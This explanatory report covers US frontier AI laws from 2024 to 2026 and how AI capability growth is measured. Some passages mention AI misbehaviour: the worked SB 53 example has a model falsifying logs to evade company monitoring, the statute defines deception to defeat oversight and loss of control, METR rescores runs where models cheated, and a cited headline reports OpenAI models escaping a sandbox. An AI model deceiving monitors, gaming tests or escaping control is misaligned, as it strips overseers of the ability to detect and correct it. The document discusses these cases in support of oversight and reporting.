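# Frontier AI regulation, 2024–2026, and the pace of capability growth

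## What is frontier AI regulation, and where did it come from?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and government policies that apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier rules apply to the model and the company that trains it, whereas most other AI rules cover particular uses, such as hiring software or deepfakes. Frontier rules mainly concern rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. They usually require developers to plan for such harms, test for them and publish an account of what they did. Governments wrote most of these rules between 2023 and 2026, chiefly in Washington, Brussels and a few US state capitals.

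### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, from writing software to analysing scientific results. In March 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. By April 2026 the frontier included Anthropic's Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

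*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Several laws apply only above a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would take about twelve days at full capacity to reach 10^26. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which publishes estimates for notable models, tracked three above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That count appears in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

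A *safety framework* is a developer's written account of how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks. Many frameworks base their safeguards on what a model can do. For example, in early 2025 Anthropic's framework required a stricter tier of protection, ASL-3, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

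A *model report*, which developers often call a system card, describes one model's test results and safeguards. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Three months later, in the report on Claude Opus 4, the company announced that it had added them because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do or enable severe harm. Bommasani and colleagues describe Google's cyberattack tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had defined a critical level, at which a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, and a lower "early warning" level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early warning level, which Google took as a sign that a revised version might reach the critical level within months.

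*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow legal meaning in the US state laws. In State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI statute, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

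- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

An AI-assisted pathogen release that killed a hundred people would qualify, but a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not.

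### Kinds of document and who enforces them

"Regulation" is a loose word for this field, since some of its best-known documents have no legal force.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | A public authority, with fines or court action |
| Executive order | A president or governor | The issuer, over government agencies; agencies can bind companies only where a statute gives them the power |
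| Code of practice | In the EU, independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Nobody directly; it is a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which the European Commission enforces |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often in negotiation with governments | Nobody, beyond public and political pressure |
| Company policy | One developer | The developer itself, unless a statute makes the policy binding |

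The last row matters most for what follows. A developer can ordinarily rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) still writes its own framework, but the law requires it to publish the framework and comply with it. If it does not, the California Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.

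### From a federal order to a vetoed bill

The first influential rules for frontier models were American. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, an older statute that lets the government demand information from industry, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from developers. Companies had to report current and planned training, who held the resulting model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), how those weights were protected, and the results of adversarial safety tests. In the interim, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

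The reporting duty did not stop anyone from releasing a model. Because it rested on an executive order, a later president could revoke it, and President Trump did so in January 2025. Most US state bills still use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations as their reference point.

Companies made broader promises than the order had demanded, but nobody could enforce them. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, in France. In its framework, each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and state what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies pledged not to develop or deploy the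 model at all.

Compliance was uneven. CSIS cites an independent tracker that graded leading developers on how well they kept the Seoul commitments. Anthropic got a B–, and every other one it graded got a C or worse. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 to limit access to Mythos to a small set of vetted organisations, it acted in line with the commitments, but no authority could have forced it to, and another company might have chosen differently.

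California tried to supply the missing force. Under the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the legislature passed in 2024, the main duties would have fallen on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. Before training began, such a developer would have needed:

- cybersecurity strong enough to prevent theft or misuse of the model;
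- a written safety and security protocol, published with redactions;
- the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, halting training and every copy of the model under the developer's control.

The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for the most serious violations, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations.

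Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored where a system was used, and so applied strict standards to basic functions as well as risky ones. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could keep pace with them. He agreed, though, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

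Supporters thought the delay itself was dangerous. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a California State Senate press release.

Newsom's complaint about adaptability was only partly fair. Under the vetoed bill, a state agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year from 2027. But the $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation, so the bill would still not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not cover such models either. It keeps the 10^26 compute threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues. This suggests that Newsom vetoed the earlier bill at least as much because of how heavy its duties were, which industry had strongly opposed, as because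 of which models it covered.

### The California Report and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what California should do instead. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

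It started from the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. If lawmakers act early, on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, a sudden jump in capability may leave no time to respond. Bommasani and colleagues proposed to ease the dilemma with rules that generate evidence. Under their "trust but verify" approach, the state would draw on developers' expertise, because developers know their own models best, but outsiders would have the means to check developers' claims. These means included public disclosure of safety practices and test results, legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harms after release.

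The working group's case for checking drew partly on the history of tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research, and oil companies, which had known more about climate change than they told the public. The group found AI developers opaque, though it did not accuse them of the same conduct. On a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about risk mitigations and 15 percent for openness about a model's effects after release.

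The technology had also advanced while the group was writing. OpenAI warned in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In the nine months since the veto, developers' own model reports had become some of the best evidence that the risks were growing, which strengthened the argument for requiring such reports.

### Why company frameworks became the core of the law

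SB 53 was the first statute to take this approach, and laws in New York and Illinois followed. All of them are built around the safety framework, a type of document that companies had already invented themselves.

Part of the reason is that the frameworks already existed. In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature noted that major developers had made them an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty would bring the others up to standard at little extra cost to companies already doing the work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that the companies also hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and gives government the job of verifying it. A framework is also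 easier to revise than a statute, which partly meets Newsom's demand for rules that keep pace.

Politics also shaped the laws, and bills repeatedly lost their stronger duties as they advanced. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined has a shutdown requirement. California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill lost a ban on deploying high-risk models. The remaining requirements were mostly things the leading companies already did.

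The result is plain in the CSIS comparison, which sets nine frameworks side by side: six state bills (SB 1047 among them), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal for legislators from Anthropic. Four duties appear in all nine:

- write a safety framework and put it into effect;
- publish it, if necessary with redactions;
- assess the risks of each model;
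- take measures to reduce those risks.

The nine agree much less about which models and which harms to cover. The EU's rules cover more models than the US state laws do, and a wider range of harms, such as violations of fundamental rights.

Many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped to shape the nine documents, so they are not nine separate endorsements of the core they share. CSIS calls this process "coevolution" and regards the shared duties as the minimum that everyone involved could accept.

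They also depend on someone checking. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to find out whether they keep them, so it must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

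- **7 February 2024:** California legislators begin work on SB 1047.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies accept the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- **June 2024:** The European Union enacts the AI Act.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **17 June 2025:** The California Report on Frontier AI Policy appears.
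- **July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.
- **July 2025:** The White House releases America's AI Action Plan.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order that sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
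- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **March 2026:** The White House recommends a federal AI law that would displace state ones.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft of the Great American AI Act.
- **June 2026:** An executive order creates a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
- **12 June 2026:** A federal export-control directive blocks access by non-US citizens to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
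- **By October 2026:** Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
- **Early December 2026:** Congress has three frontier AI bills before it, the SAFE AI Act (in draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report.
- **Early December 2026:** A White House body, the SI Force, gives frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues also report.

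## How fast are frontier capabilities growing, and how is the speed measured?

Whether regulation can keep up with AI depends partly on how fast AI is improving, which no instrument measures directly. Researchers time models against skilled people, combine test scores into an index, or estimate how much of an AI company's own work its models can do. The most widely quoted figure, from November 2026, is that the length of task the best public models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. This figure comes mainly from software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models do much worse on the messy requests that researchers at AI companies make every day, although they are improving on those too.

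### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls its measure the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in March 2025 because an ordinary benchmark score gives little idea of what a model can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of results and methods, describes the procedure:

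1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
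3. METR connects the model to software tools and runs it six times on each task. Staff then look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescore them.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes a stricter horizon at 80 percent success. It does not publish one at 99 percent, which would require many more very short tasks and could be distorted by a few faulty ones.

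A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model's time horizon measures how long its tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually take a fraction of the time people need for the tasks they can complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee who already knew the project would need much less than a working day for an eight-hour task. A horizon also applies only to the kinds of task tested. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically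 valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 the leading model on this measure was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models were reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That is nearly five doublings in about 20 months, or one about every four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks twice in that time.

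METR's original set had 170 tasks, only 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. As models began to complete most of them, METR moved to a set of 228 tasks, 31 of them long (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Only five of those 31 had measured human completion times, and the rest were estimates. By May 2026 this set was also too easy, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November set adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

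New tasks can change the result for an old model. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time also depends on the starting year:

| Starting year of the trend | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (with the old estimates for the earliest models) |
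| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is far shorter than in the long-run trend but no shorter than METR had already measured from 2024 onwards, so time horizons alone do not show that progress sped up again in 2026. Early that year, the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and that these gains would shrink once such training used a sizeable share of their compute. METR's headline trend showed no sign of a slowdown by November.

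METR treats its human task timings as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in those timings and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

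Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the assumption that multiplying the length of a task by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes as task length increases from two to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts some doubt on the apparent surge in 2024, when the best models' horizons were moving through the two-to-30-minute range, but not on the growth since early 2025, which all took place above 30 minutes.

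### Faster progress inside Anthropic

Time horizons for public models leave out the systems that companies have built but not released. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's newsletter commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

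The main published evidence is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Anthropic keeps its own version that includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace with a single jump when Mythos appeared. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. METR also examined records of training runs and training compute, benchmark scores, Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff.

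METR judged that AI assistance with research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for that judgement, so outsiders have more evidence of the acceleration than of its cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI contributed but attributes part of the change to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier whether or not researchers had help from AI.

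The phrase "twice as fast" is also hard to interpret. A one-degree rise in temperature is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like this. If ten points on an index are a bigger or smaller advance at the top than at the bottom, the true speed-up is correspondingly larger or smaller than twofold. This objection applies to any single score. It makes the exact multiple uncertain, but it isn't a reason to doubt that models improved a great deal in the year to October 2026.

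### What OpenAI's agents complete unaided

OpenAI has measured performance on something closer to ordinary work, the requests its own researchers make of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 percent to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success depended as much on the type of work as on its length. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run but only 25 percent of requests to write the code that runs models for users.

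OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had explained the method two months earlier. An AI classifier searches the agents' sessions for evidence of whether each task succeeded, and sorts tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. No person has timed the tasks, and OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which are the hardest to judge. The rise since March is therefore better evidence than the level in any one month, provided that the classifier's errors and the mix of requests stayed much the same.

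The mix may well have changed, because researchers now use agents far more. The median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI does not expect research as a whole to speed up nearly as much. As agents take over some steps, the steps they cannot do take up more of the researchers' time and slow down the rest.

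These results are hard to reconcile with a 27-hour horizon. If agents complete slightly under half of two-to-four-hour requests, their 50 percent horizon on this work is roughly two hours. The gap is wider at 80 percent reliability. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart imply a horizon 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

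Naam is right that METR's chart is a poor guide to how much office work a model can take over. But the two kinds of data differ in ways that exaggerate the gap. METR removes tasks it finds to be faulty, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something impossible. Naam's comparison also relies on time horizons that METR did not measure and that other people extrapolated from index scores. And OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, which is fast by most standards.

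### Why computing power grows at a different rate

Computing power is growing more slowly than time horizons. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to running them. Epoch expects that pace to slow.

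So growth in chip sales slowed at about the time that growth in time horizons picked up. Companies divide their chips among training, experiments and serving customers, so sales are only a loose guide to the compute behind any one model. The larger reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets this out as a product:

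effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improvement in algorithms or model design that achieves the same result with less compute. If a new method halves the operations needed, a developer can match last year's model with half the training compute, or build a better one with the same amount. This complicates laws that use training compute to decide which models to cover.

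Cotra uses the same formula to calculate what doubling progress at Anthropic would require. If hardware and better methods had each supplied half of past progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total with hardware growing as before. After allowing for other splits and for causes other than AI, Cotra settles on two to three times as fast.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, research output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. On this reasoning, Anthropic's staff would be doing about ten days' work each day.

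Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The tenfold figure depends heavily on the equal weighting, an assumption made for simplicity. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, about 12 times, but this is weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, it found the results of little use as evidence, partly because the sample was small and METR's past research had shown that people judge such things badly.

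Even if better methods now drive most of the acceleration, a shortage of chips for experiments could slow it. Davidson regards the twofold speed-up as evidence against economists who expected limited compute to prevent any large gain from extra research labour. The speed-up does not show how much more progress labour alone can produce, and Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit later.

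### Uneven progress and slower adoption

Most of these measurements come from work where success is easy to check. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and a computer can test whether a program runs or a proof holds far more easily than whether a research plan was wise. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of capability and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that other kinds of work might not have sped up in the same way. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when assessors judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

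The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Some of METR's latest results fit that description. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

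It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so models are also improving at open-ended work. But there is no common scale for comparing that improvement with a tenfold rise in time horizon. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Developers therefore know least about progress in the kind of judgement that fully automating research would require.

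For regulation, it matters whether a danger involves checkable tasks or open-ended problems. Breaking into a computer system is checkable, since the attacker either gets in or does not, and METR draws some of its tasks from cybersecurity. Models' weak judgement on open-ended problems therefore offers little reassurance about cyberattacks, but more about harms that would require a model to plan and adapt over months in the physical world.

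Adoption also trails capability. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff and paid contractors, report that the number of active users of the company's Codex agent grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Almost everyone at OpenAI used it, but adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect this kind of lag to persist, because people and organisations change more slowly than models do.

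Slow adoption of AI across the economy would give governments more time to deal with its effects on jobs, schools and public services. It would help less with the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address, because a single capable user could cause such harm soon after a model's release.

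## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for frontier developers. Under all three, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about the most serious incidents. No developer needs a state's approval to train or release a model. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the other two start a year later. Almost all the evidence about enforcement therefore comes from California, where the reporting rule did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026.

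### Who has to comply with SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, sets out duties for two groups. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

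SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers only to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, respect whistleblowers' rights and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Its civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the Attorney General cannot seek a fine under the law if a smaller one fails to report an incident.

### What a safety framework must contain

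A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten topics:

- its use of national, international and industry standards;
- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company tests for them;
- the safeguards it applies in response to the results;
- its review of those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
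- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- when it updates the framework, and how much a model must change before it needs a new report;
- the protection of unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens;
- the risks from its own use of its models, including models that get around human oversight.

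The legislature chose the topics companies must address and let each company decide the content. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but don't have to meet a particular standard. A company could therefore set a very high threshold for danger and still comply.

### One developer's path through the law

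Larkfield, an invented company in San Francisco, had revenue of $650 million in 2025. On 2 February 2026 it starts training a model, planning to use 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage alone would cross the threshold, but SB 53 counts the total that a developer intends to use across both. Larkfield is therefore a large frontier developer from the first day of training. It must have a framework on its website by that day, because newcomers get no grace period, but it does not have to notify the state. If its 2025 revenue had been $400 million, it would have had only the lighter duties until January 2027, however fast its sales grew in 2026.

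During the spring, Larkfield's engineers use the model in their own work, and an outside firm tests it. Neither counts as deployment, so no public report is due yet. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Larkfield must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Larkfield releases the model on 1 June and must publish its model report by then. Any frontier developer's report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Because Larkfield is a large developer, it must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing all this is enough. Larkfield may redact trade secrets or details that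 would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

If Larkfield's chief executive announced that outside biologists had tested the model when none had, the company would probably break the ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company follows its framework, but not reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

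On 10 July, Larkfield's staff discover that the model has been falsifying activity logs during ordinary coding work to avoid the company's monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This is a critical safety incident, so Larkfield must report it to Cal OES within 15 days, by 25 July. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

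SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury;
- actual harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

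If thieves copied Larkfield's weights and nobody got hurt, the company would have nothing to report.

If managers decide to keep quiet about the falsified logs, an employee whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior with the power to act. Larkfield may not punish the employee or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If Larkfield dismisses the employee, and the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower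 law.

On 1 September, Larkfield changes its framework so that its strictest biological safeguards start at a higher level of capability. It must publish the new version, with a justification, by 1 October. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. Larkfield must also review its framework at least once a year.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain red lines. SB 53 allows a company to withdraw such a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons.

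Larkfield would break the law if it released the June model without safeguards that its framework required at the time. Only the Attorney General could then sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or a false statement. That maximum is about 0.15 percent of Larkfield's annual revenue. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first serious violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

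### How New York moved towards California

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the main text.

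Most of the new text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 almost word for word. The compute and revenue thresholds, the ten framework topics, the definition of a critical safety incident, the model reports and the 30-day rule for framework changes are the same. But New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This could make it easier for New York to reject a vague framework.

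The main remaining differences are in supervision. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will receive incident reports. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting requirements, so the state could require more without a new statute. Cal OES has no comparable general power under SB 53.

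Large developers will also have to register in New York before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. To register, a developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the main duties and up to $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section of its own.

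The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the amended statute, which replaced the original start date of ninety days after signing. Published accounts give three different starting dates, including 19 March 2026 in Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* and 1 July 2027 in JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

The March date was correct under the original wording. The governor signed the amendment eight days after that date (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so on a literal reading, the original act was in force for those eight days. The July date has no basis in the amended text.

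### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Another law firm's guide, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), gives 7 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its largest duties, the safety framework and an annual independent audit, do not apply until 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

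The other duties in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* largely follow California's. Developers must publish the same model reports, but large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The ban on false statements and most of the whistleblower protections are also the same. Illinois took its 72-hour deadline, registration scheme and higher penalties from New York.

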